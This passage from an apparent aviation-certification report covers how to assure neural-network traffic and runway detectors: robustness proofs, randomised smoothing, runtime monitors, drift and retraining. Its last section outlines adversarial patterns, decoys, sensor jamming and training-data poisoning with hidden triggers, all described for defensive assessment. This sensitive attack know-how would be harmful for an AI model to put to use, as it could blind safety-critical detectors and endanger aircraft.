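For a classifier, which gives a whole image one label, the usual claim is local robustness. Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, define a network N as ε-locally robust at an image x₀ if, for every image x,

‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ argmax N(x) = argmax N(x₀).

The left side means that no pixel of x differs from the same pixel of x₀ by more than ε. The right side means that both images get the same top-scoring label. A network that gives both images the same wrong label would also satisfy this definition, so analysts normally start from images that the network classifies correctly.

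Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series, a 2023 standard on formal methods, warns that a guarantee for one image does not extend to other images in the data set. A global property would cover every possible input. Engineers can specify one for a collision-avoidance network that takes distances and speeds, because they know which values are valid, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show an aircraft.

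An analysis has three possible outcomes: a proof of the claim, a counterexample (an input in the set that breaks the claim), or an undecided result because the bounds were too loose or the computer ran out of time.

### Bounding a network's output

The simplest proofs use interval propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2a − b), where a lies in [0.4, 0.6] and b in [0.1, 0.3]. The smallest value of 2a − b is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so the maximum with zero changes nothing and the output lies in [0.5, 1.1]. If the system reports an aircraft whenever the output exceeds 0.4, these two calculations prove that it will do so for all of the infinitely many permitted values of a and b.

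The ranges become too wide over several layers. Suppose a second unit computes max(0, a + b), which lies in [0.5, 0.9], and the next layer subtracts it from the first. Interval propagation gives a range of [−0.4, 0.6], but the true difference is a − 2b, which lies in [−0.2, 0.4]. The lowest value of the first unit occurs at a = 0.4 and the highest value of the second at a = 0.6, and the method does not track that both units receive the same a. After one subtraction, the computed range is about 1.7 times as wide as the true one. If ten layers each added the same factor, it would be about 165 times as wide, and almost any claim would be undecided.

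Better methods bound each unit with linear functions of a and b, which preserves the connection. In this example they give the exact answer. They lose precision only where a unit's input h could be either negative or positive, because max(0, h) then has a corner that no linear function can match. If h lies between −1 and 1, the tightest linear upper bound is (h + 1)/2, which gives 0.5 at h = 0, where the true output is 0.

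An exact solver removes this error by treating "off" and "on" as separate cases for each uncertain unit. Twenty such units have about a million combinations, and 100 have about 10³⁰. Solvers avoid checking most of them by splitting one unit at a time and discarding any branch that the straight-line bounds already settle, but the amount of computation can still grow exponentially.

It therefore makes sense to use the exact solver last. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, does this for a small Airbus network that predicts stress in an aircraft's structure. An attack first searches for counterexamples. If it finds none, Ducoffe uses straight-line bounds to try to prove that none exist, and passes only the unresolved cases to the exact solver. About 45% of 1,000 test points were unstable, and the attack alone found all of these. The slower tools were still necessary because an attack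 can fail to find a counterexample even when one exists.

### Sampling noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior, so it works with much larger networks. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that this vote cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

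R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A noisy copy gets the top label with probability at least p₁ and any other label with probability at most p₂. With two classes, p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p₁). For σ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

This radius of 0.58 allows only a small change when spread evenly across an image. It limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. If every pixel in a 32 × 32 grey image shifts equally, each can change by at most 0.58/32, or 1.8% of the full pixel range. In a 224 × 224 grey image, the limit is 0.26%.

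The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate p₁ exactly. To claim that it is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, the analyst needs 688 noisy copies that all receive the same label. Up to one such bound in 1,000 may be too high, and the radius based on it may be too large. If the bound is correct, no change within the radius can alter the result of the vote. This evidence is acceptable for R3 if the developers state the confidence and the aircraft uses the vote, since the original network has no such guarantee. At 30 frames a second, voting with 688 copies means running the network 20,640 times a second.

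DEM, the method of Katz and colleagues, also samples around an image, but it does so during operation to decide whether to trust a single answer. It creates 1,000 random variations within a distance ε of the input and counts how many keep the original label. If the count exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the answer; otherwise, it refers the answer to a person. A calibration step tries many combinations of ε and threshold on genuine and adversarial images, then chooses the best pair for each label.

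Katz and colleagues tested DEM on two networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. The adversarial images differed from genuine ones by at most 0.5% in any pixel. For the aeroplane class on one network, DEM caught 92% of the adversarial images but accepted only 63% of the genuine ones, so a person would have to review more than a third of the correct answers. For frogs, both figures were 99%. Katz and colleagues claim in their introduction that some classes meet aerospace requirements, but conclude in their evaluation that the results as a whole do not. The second statement is safer, because the aeroplane test on that network used 393 adversarial images, and even catching all of them would support only a miss rate below 0.8%.

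The test also left out images that the networks misclassified without any attack, which matters for haze. If a network fails to detect an aircraft in a hazy image, it will probably also miss it in 1,000 slight variations of that image, and DEM would accept the wrong answer. DEM is therefore a candidate runtime monitor to be judged under R4, but it doesn't prove anything about the worst case.

### An Airbus classifier for taxiing

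An exact solver has been useful on an aviation prototype. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) analysed an Airbus network that labels an object near a taxiing aircraft as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. The images came from a project that recorded video on 400 flights. The team cropped a 224 × 224 pixel greyscale square around each object and shrank it to 32 × 32. The network has about 8,000 units of the max(0, h) type. The team analysed only the 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) that the network classified correctly. Airbus does not plan to use this version in a product.

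The team defined three perturbation sets, and the limits below assume pixel values from 0 to 1:

- **Noise:** every pixel may change independently by up to ε.
- **Brightness:** all pixels shift together by the same amount, up to β.
- **Contrast:** each pixel's difference from a fixed grey level, 0.2585, is multiplied by a factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

Brightness and contrast each need one variable, which the team added to the network as an extra input, while noise needs 1,024 variables. The average proof took 70 to 84 seconds for brightness, 315 seconds for noise of 0.05 and 1,887 seconds for noise of 0.1. These averages exclude queries that timed out.

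The sets are also nested, so a proof for brightness shifts up to 0.3 covers shifts up to 0.2, and any counterexample within 0.2 also lies within 0.3. The team wanted results for 30 combinations of noise and brightness per image. Its algorithm follows the boundary between the proved and refuted combinations and infers the rest, which avoided 59% of the solver runs. For contrast, a binary search avoided 62%. Even so, the solver ran more than 17,000 times, with a limit of 6¼ hours per query and 80 hours per image. The noise and brightness results cover the 1,097 images that stayed within the overall limit. In the table, the number of undecided noise cases is the total minus the proofs and counterexamples.

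| Perturbation set | Images | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness up to 0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise up to 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Contrast, γ up to 0.5 | 1,145 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ up to 0.9 | 1,145 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to the other two disturbances. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because the noise set with a limit of 0.05 contains every brightness shift up to 0.05 and a vast number of patterns that a sensor would almost never produce by chance. A counterexample shows that a harmful pattern exists, but not how often it will occur. The brightness formula, by contrast, leaves out a realistic case. It sets no upper limit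 on pixel values, whereas a real sensor saturates, so the 958 proofs don't cover an overexposed image.

### Larger networks and object detectors

EASA has examined the same techniques with the American avionics company Collins Aerospace in a joint project, ForMuLA, which ended with a report in April 2023. According to EASA, the project showed that formal methods can help assess the stability, robustness and intended behaviour of a learned model, but that the tools need further development to handle larger models. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance staff on the ground. In slides about the project, Cofer (2023) calls formal methods an "anticipated means of compliance" for some of EASA's objectives. This does not amount to approval, since EASA says that the report does not recommend specific methods or tools.

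Collins also contributed three networks to an annual contest for verification tools, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The networks estimate the remaining life of components and have 400 to 800 inputs. Only 2 to 16 of these inputs vary at once in the robustness tasks, whereas a camera image can vary in every pixel. Other tasks check whether the estimate moves in the right direction when an input changes, or stays within an expected range. All of these checks are useful for a component such as a bearing.

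The contest's scoring is a good model for an assessor. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for an undecided result, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. It therefore needs fifteen correct results to make up for one wrong answer.

The largest network in the 2025 contest has 138 million parameters, but parameter count is a poor guide to what the tools can do. The tasks for that network range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and some of them may be beyond every tool. The contest's vision transformers, a newer type of image network, give a better idea of the difficulty. Their designers cut them to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The permitted change is one brightness level per pixel (1/255).

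Object detectors are even harder to verify. Kaulen and colleagues include a simplified YOLO detector that takes 52 × 52-pixel images, but fewer than half of the competing teams voted to include it in the main part of the contest. If a camera spread 52 pixels across a 60° field of view, an aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan would be a sixth of a pixel wide at 3 km. The contest includes no full-size traffic detector, so it offers little support for an R3 claim about one.

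A detector also needs a different property because it outputs boxes instead of one label, so the analyst has to specify how far a box may move. *AVOIDDS* and most other work score boxes by intersection over union, which can be the wrong measure. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) counts a runway detection as robust only if the box also encloses the whole runway, because a later step needs at least three visible corners to calculate the aircraft's position. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 20 high, and the required overlap is 0.5. A prediction that cuts 5 pixels off one end has an overlap of 0.95 but fails, while a prediction of 110 by 24 pixels that surrounds the true box has an overlap of only 0.76 but passes. For a traffic detector, a suitable property might be that every image in the set produces a box centred within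 two pixels of the intruder's centre. The runway work relies on conformal prediction, which controls errors on average, so its results belong under R2.

### Fog, camera movement and unfamiliar aircraft

The main objection to R3 is that small pixel changes do not represent the conditions that cause accidents. Suppose a pixel on a dark aircraft has the value 0.2 and the fog has a brightness of 0.8. Fog that halves the contrast raises the pixel to 0.5, a change of 0.3. A noise limit large enough to include this image would also allow many images that no weather could produce. Even at a smaller limit of 0.2, Elboher and colleagues could prove robustness for only 2 of their 1,097 images.

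One reply is to define the set by physics, so that it contains the foggy images and little else. The fog formula from the first section can be rewritten as

I = A + t·(J − A), with t = e^(−βd),

which has the same form as the contrast formula in the Airbus study. The 839 contrast proofs for γ = 0.5 therefore already cover an even haze that removes up to half the contrast, provided that the haze is a dark grey of 0.2585. Daylight fog is brighter, so an analyst would have to repeat the work with a higher value, but the method would be the same. The proof would still leave out the loss of fine detail, and covering the effect of distance would require a distance for every pixel.

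*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026), from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, applies the same idea to camera movement. It describes mathematically how each pixel's value changes as the camera turns or shifts. The resulting curves are too irregular for a solver, so the method encloses each one between straight-line segments. It fits the segments to sampled points, uses the curve's steepest possible slope to calculate how far the curve could stray between samples, and moves the segments outwards by that amount. For example, if a pixel has the values 0.50 and 0.52 at angles 0.1° apart, and can change by at most 2 per degree, its value cannot exceed 0.51 + 0.10 = 0.61 between them.

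The results were poor for a network that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. The method proved that the network's answer was stable for 16% of test images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it rotated by up to 1°. The developers had not trained this network for robustness. The network may still be stable on some of the remaining images, because the straight-line segments also enclose images that no camera movement would produce. The method proved nothing for traffic-sign networks. Solving took about an hour and a half on average, and 178 queries ran out of time.

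The analysis of camera shifts also assumes a nearly flat scene, such as a runway or a road sign. An intruder in front of distant hills breaks this assumption because the two move differently in the image as the camera shifts. Rotation about the camera's centre doesn't require a flat scene, so Durand and colleagues could in principle cover vibration of a traffic camera, but only for small angles. With the 4,096-pixel camera from the earlier sections, a rotation of 1° moves the image by 62 pixels, almost five times the width of the aircraft at 3 km.

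Where no formula exists, a second network can generate the images. In one set of contest tasks described by Kaulen and colleagues, a generator draws a road scene from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. The analyst connects the generator to a network that estimates the distance from the image, then proves a bound on the error for whole ranges of those five numbers. This covers realistic variation that no pixel limit could describe. But the proof holds only for scenes the generator can draw, and someone has to show that these resemble real ones.

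Worst-case analysis does not cover an aircraft type that is missing from the data. Changing the brightness, camera angle or fog density does not turn an aeroplane into an airship, and a generator trained without airships is unlikely to produce one. The objection is correct on this point. An R3 entry should therefore name its perturbation sets, as in "R3 for brightness shifts up to 0.1". Evidence about new aircraft types has to come from the data and tests of R1 and R2 or from the protections of R4.

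### What an undecided result does to the level

For noise up to 0.05, the analysis of the Airbus classifier produced 235 proofs, 325 counterexamples and 537 undecided cases. Only 21% of these images have a proof, or 18% of all 1,342 test images, which include those the network got wrong and those that exceeded the time limit. From the same results, a developer could truthfully say that the analysis found no counterexample for 70% of the images, or that it proved 42% of the cases it decided.

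R3 should use this last figure and treat an undecided image as unproved. Otherwise weak tools would score well, since a solver that stopped after one second would find few counterexamples. The thresholds agreed in advance should therefore include the required share, the perturbation sets and the time limit. An undecided result counts against R3 for that set but does not affect R2, because it is not evidence that the measured error rates were wrong.

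The proved share is measured on a sample. For brightness shifts up to 0.5, the classifier has proofs for 958 of the 1,342 images, or 71%. If the images were independent, the 95% lower bound for similar images would be 69%. Images from the same flight are not independent, so the real bound is lower. R3 therefore combines certainty about each proved image with a statistical estimate for the images the aircraft will encounter.

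Developers who fall short can run the solver for longer, retrain the network or claim a smaller set. Reducing the brightness limit from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the classifier's proved share from 71% to 80%. The smaller claim is useful only if brightness shifts above 0.1 are rare in service or something else on the aircraft detects them. If the solver finds a counterexample, rather than leaving the case undecided, engineers should examine the image, judge whether the camera could ever record it, and add it to the hazard analysis if so.

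## Evidence from monitors, system architecture and service

R4 requires evidence that the aircraft stays safe when its detector is wrong. R5 requires evidence that the safety case made before approval still holds after years of new routes, ageing lenses and software updates. Both levels concern the whole aircraft, so a developer cannot reach either by testing the network alone.

### Checks before and after the network

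A monitor can check the flight conditions, the image or the network's output for problems. Dario and colleagues fitted a runway detector with one monitor of each kind and ran the monitors in sequence.

The first monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach. In flight, these values would come from GPS and inertial sensors, so the monitor uses ordinary rules that engineers can verify like other software. It can respond only to what the aircraft measures. The runway data set has no weather records, so this monitor cannot detect fog.

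The second monitor checks the image before the network runs. It compares brightness, saturation, entropy and edge density with their distributions in the training images, and flags values beyond a threshold such as the most extreme 1%. If each of the four checks rejects 1% of ordinary images, together they reject between 1% and 4%, depending on how much the rejections overlap. At 30 frames a second, a 4% rejection rate flags more than one ordinary frame every second, so a designer would probably require several flagged frames in a row before acting.

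Unfamiliarity is also only a rough guide to error, because a network may process an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. The third monitor therefore checks values inside the network. Dario and colleagues recorded the last-layer values for every correct detection in training, grouped them and found the range of each group. In flight, the monitor flags a detection whose values fall outside all the ranges.

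The monitor works better for runways than for traffic because it needs a detection to examine, and a missed aircraft may produce none. An empty output is suspicious on an approach, where the camera should always see a runway, but normal in open sky.

Uncertainty estimates have a similar weakness to average accuracy. When a network reports 90% confidence, it should be right nine times in ten. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, illustrates how an estimate can pass this test overall but fail it under particular conditions. He also asks what a monitor should do with a new combination of familiar features, such as haze with low sun when the training images show them only separately. Rejecting the combination reduces flying time even if the network can handle it, but accepting it requires evidence that nobody has collected.

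A plausibility check then looks for impossible outputs, such as an intruder that jumps across the image or vanishes between frames. It can catch a lost track, but not an aircraft that the detector never reported. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) discusses a method from the car industry that enlarges each predicted box enough to guarantee that it contains the whole object. The proof requires some overlap between the original box and the object, so, like the plausibility check, the method does not cover an object that the detector missed completely.

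When a check fails, the system has to alert the pilot or switch to a simpler function. An alert is useful only if the pilot has time to find the intruder, and an uncrewed aircraft may have nobody to alert.

### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a simple, verified function takes over when a complex one misbehaves. The main standard is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards body ASTM. It replaced a 2017 version, and ASTM lists it as the active edition. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of the FAA, Boeing and DLR, explained the reasoning behind the revision. Their involvement shows official interest but does not make the standard an accepted means of compliance.

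The architecture has an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. Engineers must develop all of these to the level the safety assessment requires. The complex function can be anything not developed to aviation standards, including a neural network or a car part.

In ASTM's main example, the complex function is a human pilot. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on American F-16s lets the pilot fly until impact is imminent, then gives control to an autopilot that steers away from the ground. The system returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear. It does not need to determine whether the pilot is disoriented or unconscious, because it can detect the danger from the aircraft's motion and the terrain. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that this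 system contains no neural network. Monitoring traffic is harder because there is no map of other aircraft comparable to a map of the ground.

ASTM distinguishes the outer bounds of safe behaviour from an inner threshold at which the monitor acts. The gap between them has to allow for every delay. In the earlier example, the avoidance manoeuvre must begin while an intruder approaching at 100 metres per second is still 2 km away. If the monitor needs two seconds to confirm a fault and the recovery function needs one second to take over, the threshold must be set at 2.3 km.

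The protected conditions are those in which a monitor and a recovery function both work:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M.

D_RF is the set of conditions that the recovery functions cover, and D_M is the set that the monitors cover. If the monitor works only by day and the escape climb only below 10,000 feet, the system protects only daytime flight below 10,000 feet. ASTM requires the designer to ensure that the system operates only within those conditions.

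### How many misses remain

Suppose the network misses 1 encounter in 100 and the monitor catches 90% of those misses. The share that remains is

0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.001,

or 1 encounter in 1,000. This result holds only if the 90% refers to encounters that this network misses. A developer who measured it on a general collection of foggy and blurred images has a different quantity.

The network and monitor may also fail for the same reason. An intruder that is only a few pixels wide could escape the network without changing the image enough to trigger the monitor. Let p be the network's miss rate, β the share of misses with a cause that also defeats the monitor, and c the monitor's catch rate for the others. The remaining miss rate is

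p·[β + (1 − β)(1 − c)].

The table applies this formula to 10,000 encounters, of which the network misses 100.

| Misses with a shared cause (β) | Remaining misses if c = 90% | Remaining misses if c = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 |
| 20% | 28 | 21 |
| 50% | 55 | 51 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

When a shared cause is behind one miss in five, a far better monitor removes only 7 of the 28 remaining misses. The developers would gain more by finding and removing that cause.

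Recovery can fail even after the monitor catches a miss. If the recovery function succeeds in 95% of the encounters where the monitor triggers it, the rate of uncontained misses in the simple example is 0.01 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.00145, or about 1 in 690 encounters.

The monitor also does not greatly reduce the testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of misses, an assessor must see it catch all of 29 independent misses. At one miss per 100 encounters, that takes about 2,900 encounters. Under the rule of three from R2, about 3,000 encounters without an uncontained miss would demonstrate the 1-in-1,000 rate directly. Developers can provoke misses sooner with fog or glare, but the catch rate would apply to provoked misses, which may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

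False alarms reduce the benefit of this protection. Suppose the monitor also triggers in 5% of the 9,900 encounters that the network handles correctly. It then raises 495 false alarms and 90 justified ones. If the aircraft responds by climbing, each false alarm wastes fuel and could bring it into another aircraft's path. The monitor would do more harm than good if more than 18% of the needless climbs created a danger as serious as a missed intruder.

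A false-alarm rate of 5% may be optimistic. DEM, the sampling monitor from the previous section, rejected more than a third of the genuine aeroplane pictures on one network. Those pictures were small photographs, so the result does not transfer directly to an airborne camera.

Dario and colleagues therefore score monitors on safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. In the example with 5% false alarms, these are roughly 90 misses caught, 10 left and 495 good encounters interrupted. Their test set contains 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector has not seen, plus 15 degraded versions of each image. The degraded versions keep the original position data, so only the two monitors other than the position check can help with them.

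ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching back and forth. For R4, the thresholds agreed in advance should cover both the false-alarm rate and the catch rate. Otherwise, a developer could reach any catch rate by making the monitor trigger constantly.

### When a second sensor is independent

A second sensor helps most when its failures have different causes from the camera's. Separate hardware is not enough, as these illustrative cases show.

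| Second source | What it can cover | What it may share with the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Identical camera and network | A broken lens or lost power | Haze, glare and every weakness of the trained model |
| Another network using the same camera | Some errors of the first network | Bad images, and gaps in the data if both use the same training set |
| Infrared camera | Darkness | Thick fog; distant targets too small to resolve |
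| Radar | Darkness, glare and most haze | Small aircraft, which can be both hard to see and weak reflectors |
| Receiver for other aircraft's radio position reports | Poor visibility | Small aircraft that carry no transmitter |

The last two rows show how the intruder itself can make several sources fail together. A small glider may be hard for the camera to detect, reflect little radar energy and transmit nothing, so all three sources could miss it even if they share no parts. A fault in a shared computer, a shared power supply or the program that combines the results could also disable several sources at once.

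Engineers can look for such connections by counting joint failures. Suppose the camera misses 100 of 10,000 encounters and the radar misses 500. If the failures were independent, they would both miss the same encounter about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 times. A count of 30 would be strong evidence of a shared cause, and sorting those failures by weather and aircraft type might reveal the cause. A count of 5 would be less conclusive, because tests that use only metal aeroplanes cannot reveal a shared problem with gliders.

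Fenn and colleagues describe a monitor with its own sensing channel, which does not have to find aircraft but checks for conditions known to degrade the network, such as low visibility. They also report that proponents of another architecture object that the main perception system will surely be better resourced and more capable than the monitor's. This is a strong argument against a cheap second detector, but a weaker one against an instrument that only measures visibility, since that is a much simpler task than recognising an aircraft.

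### Does containment remove the burden or move it?

Aviation practice supports the case for containment. Under the SAE standard ARP4754A, a simple monitor developed to DAL A can supervise a more complex conventional function developed to DAL C. Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that runtime assurance works well in aviation. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems, until engineers can prove the properties of neural network controllers.

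*Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024), a set of slides by NASA researchers for an FAA meeting, describes three parts that the argument must contain. A holistic argument shows that the specified components, under stated assumptions about their surroundings, will together meet the safety requirement. An independence argument uses the architecture to show which components matter at each level of assurance. A detailed argument shows that those components behave as specified.

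For an uncrewed aircraft with a camera for detecting air traffic, the holistic argument might be that the camera finds intruders in clear air and a visibility sensor makes the aircraft leave hazy air. The independence argument would be that no fault in the camera or its neural network can disable the visibility sensor or the exit manoeuvre. The detailed argument would contain test results for each part. It would also need the network's miss rate in clear air, because the visibility sensor offers no protection there.

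*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) adds a method for choosing monitors. Engineers derive one set from the input requirements, another from the assumptions about the environment and a third from the output requirements. The monitors must not disturb the system they observe. The paper leaves open how much evidence would be sufficient at each level of criticality. Neogi cautions that current standards limit how far architecture can reduce the required assurance level.

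Fenn and colleagues spell out those limits for a system in which the monitor, switch and recovery function are at DAL A:

1. The learned function must still reach at least DAL C, and the developers may claim the reduction only once in the whole design.
2. The system must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

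They consider the third condition achievable through separation but doubt whether anyone can meet the first two for a neural network. No agreed method exists for demonstrating that a neural network meets DAL C. A monitor that catches 90% of misses fails the second condition, even if it is useful. Many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are also learned from data, so they raise the same assurance question. Ganesh Pai co-wrote both this paper and the NASA report by Agogino and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

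Whether containment can compensate for weak evidence about a network depends on what the monitor has to recognise. It can do so when a simple measurement reveals the danger and a safe response is always available, as with a minimum height above known terrain. A monitor that must notice aircraft the network has missed in clear air is itself a traffic detector, so containment fails here because the monitor's developers would have to provide the same evidence that the network's developers lacked. Between these cases, containment replaces some of the evidence needed about the network with evidence that is easier to obtain. With a visibility sensor, for example, developers no longer have to show that the network works in haze, but they still have to show that it detects small gliders.

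The simple fallback function must also be good enough for the time it spends in control. If a monitor hands over to it on one flight in three, its limitations will largely determine how safe the aircraft is. ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for designing the complex function well. R4 requires R2 first on the same principle.

### Recording, drift and withdrawal

R5 begins with records for finding and explaining failures. Neogi asks what minimum information investigators would need to reconstruct a learned system's performance after an accident. Her candidates include the inputs, the state of the system and environment, the decision logic and the software version.

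Keeping every image may be impractical. A 12-megapixel camera that stores one byte per pixel at 30 frames a second produces about 1.3 terabytes an hour. The aircraft could instead record every detection and every monitor alarm, and keep the preceding minute of images whenever an alarm occurs. This would leave out failures that triggered no alarm, so the recorder should also save images at random times and from any encounter in which a radio report reveals an aircraft that the camera did not detect. Intruders without transmitters would still be underrepresented.

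Drift is a change in service that makes the original evidence less relevant. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), from the University of the Witwatersrand, recommends continuously comparing inputs and outputs with a baseline from training. Input drift, such as a gradual loss of contrast from a scratched lens, may be detectable within hours because every image provides data. A rise in the miss rate takes much longer to detect.

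Suppose the permitted miss rate is 1% and the operator reviews 500 independent encounters. A system exactly at the limit would be expected to miss five. Over those encounters, a rule that withdraws the function after ten misses has about a 3% chance of withdrawing such a system, but only a 54% chance of withdrawing one whose true miss rate has doubled to 2%. A lower threshold would detect the increase sooner but cause more needless withdrawals.

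A sensible plan therefore uses several triggers. A modest change in the images could start an investigation, a larger one could restrict flights to clear daylight, and a single uncontained miss could suspend the function until engineers understand the cause. The plan should specify who makes each decision and how quickly. Published guidance offers little help here, since *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* concludes that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or depends on processes led by developers and operators.

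### Retraining and models that keep learning

Most proposals for aviation assume a frozen model, whose parameters do not change after training. Engineers may collect data in service, train a new model on the ground and replace the old one. Agogino and colleagues treat the replacement as a new static model, which fits the rule that R2 and R3 lapse after retraining.

Parts of the R4 evidence also lapse. Engineers must rebuild the monitor that checks values in the network's last layer, because those values mean something different in the new network. They must also measure the monitor's catch rate again, since the new network will miss different encounters. A check on image brightness can stay if its reference data remain valid. The visibility sensor needs no new hardware tests, but engineers must confirm that its threshold still matches the conditions in which the new network fails.

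A better average is not enough to approve a model update, because the new model may fail in encounters that the old one handled. If the old model missed 10 of 1,000 encounters and the new one misses 8 of the same 1,000, 6 of those 8 could be new failures. Engineers should examine each new failure and then run the new model alongside the old one in flight, without letting the new one control anything.

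ASTM's 2021 edition is more permissive and allows upgrades to the complex function after certification with as little change to the approval as possible. Neogi holds that evolving components need to be re-evaluated to check whether they still satisfy their safety arguments. The two positions are compatible if the original argument relied only on the monitor and recovery function. If it also relied on the network missing no more than 1 encounter in 100, someone has to measure that rate again.

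*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* reports that the FAA separates "learned" AI, which is trained before deployment, from "learning" AI, which adapts during operation and needs additional oversight through runtime monitoring and continued safety evaluation. If a model changes after every flight, its measured error rate is out of date after one flight, and each aircraft in a fleet may soon carry a different model.

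The aircraft also lacks reliable labels to learn from. If the camera misses a glider and no other sensor reports it, the system may train on that image as an example of empty sky, making it more likely to repeat the miss. A continually learning detector could still keep R1 if the operating conditions and data records remain under control. It could not keep R2 unless its developers proved that every permitted update stays within the error limits. It would be safer for the aircraft only to collect examples and for engineers to retrain the detector on the ground.

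## Deliberate attack and military airworthiness

The evidence for R2, R4 and R5 rests on the assumption that nobody is trying to make the aircraft fail. An opponent looks for the input that the detector handles worst, repeats it, and may also attack the monitor, the second sensor or the data for the next model. Military authorities have to expect such opponents, and they approve aircraft under their own rules.

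### Where an attacker can interfere

Attacks can target different phases of a model's life, as the European Defence Agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems* (2025) explains. For a camera or infrared sensor, four kinds matter most:

| Attack | Example | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altered object | A printed pattern hides a vehicle from the detector | Miss rates for ordinary vehicles no longer apply |
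| Decoy | A dummy tank looks real in infrared | The false-alarm rate depends on how many dummies the enemy builds |
| Sensor interference | A bright lamp or an infrared jammer spoils the image | Glare occurs whenever the enemy wants it |
| Poisoned training data | Altered images teach the network a hidden behaviour | Ordinary tests may never trigger the behaviour |

The British company Advai has made altered objects for the Ministry of Defence. *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, a case study from DASA, the ministry's innovation fund, describes the company's work with Dstl on printable patterns that disrupt recognition systems. Advai's chief executive says a drone might mistake a van for a tree or fail to detect a vehicle at all. The case study gives no success rates, viewing distances or detector names.

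Poisoning is the hardest of the four to find by testing. If a marking that triggers hidden behaviour appears in one in a million ordinary images, a test set of 10,000 images has a 1% chance of containing it. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on records of where each training image came from and who could have changed it. The test data need the same protection, because an attacker who can delete difficult images from a test set could help a poor detector pass R2.

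### What each H grade requires

**At H0, the developers have no threat model.** A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can reach, and of which attacks the developers have chosen to exclude. For the traffic camera on an uncrewed aircraft, it might describe someone who wants to hide a small aircraft, can cover its surface with any pattern and has a copy of the detector, but cannot touch the camera or the training data. It might exclude lasers because the designers accept that a laser will blind the camera and have planned for the uncrewed aircraft to land without the camera. Without such limits, testers would not know when they had finished. A team that has written a threat model but tested nothing should also stay at H0.

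**H1 covers a list of known attacks.** The assessor should report each attack separately and judge the system by the worst result, because an enemy will choose whichever attack works best.

**H2 requires independent attackers who adapt to the defences.** Suppose developers add a filter that rejects 95 of 100 known patterns because they look garish. An attacker who knows about the filter will make a pattern that looks ordinary. Advai reports that it can already do this by optimising its textures to resemble existing patterns. Research on image classifiers suggests that the problem is common. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. They defeated six completely and one partly with attacks designed around the defences.

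A system's grade shouldn't depend on keeping its defence secret, though secrecy may delay an attacker. An enemy can learn how the defence works by recovering a crashed aircraft, stealing files, or sending test images to a copy of the system and studying its outputs. Advai also says it can create effective textures on a "black-box" basis, meaning without access to the network's interior.

Testers need to report how much effort they put into an H2 result. If three specialists with full access fail to hide an aircraft in 20 days, that is useful evidence, but the rule of three does not apply because the specialists are not a random sample of future attackers. A proof from R3, where one exists, is stronger because it covers every attack within the perturbation set.

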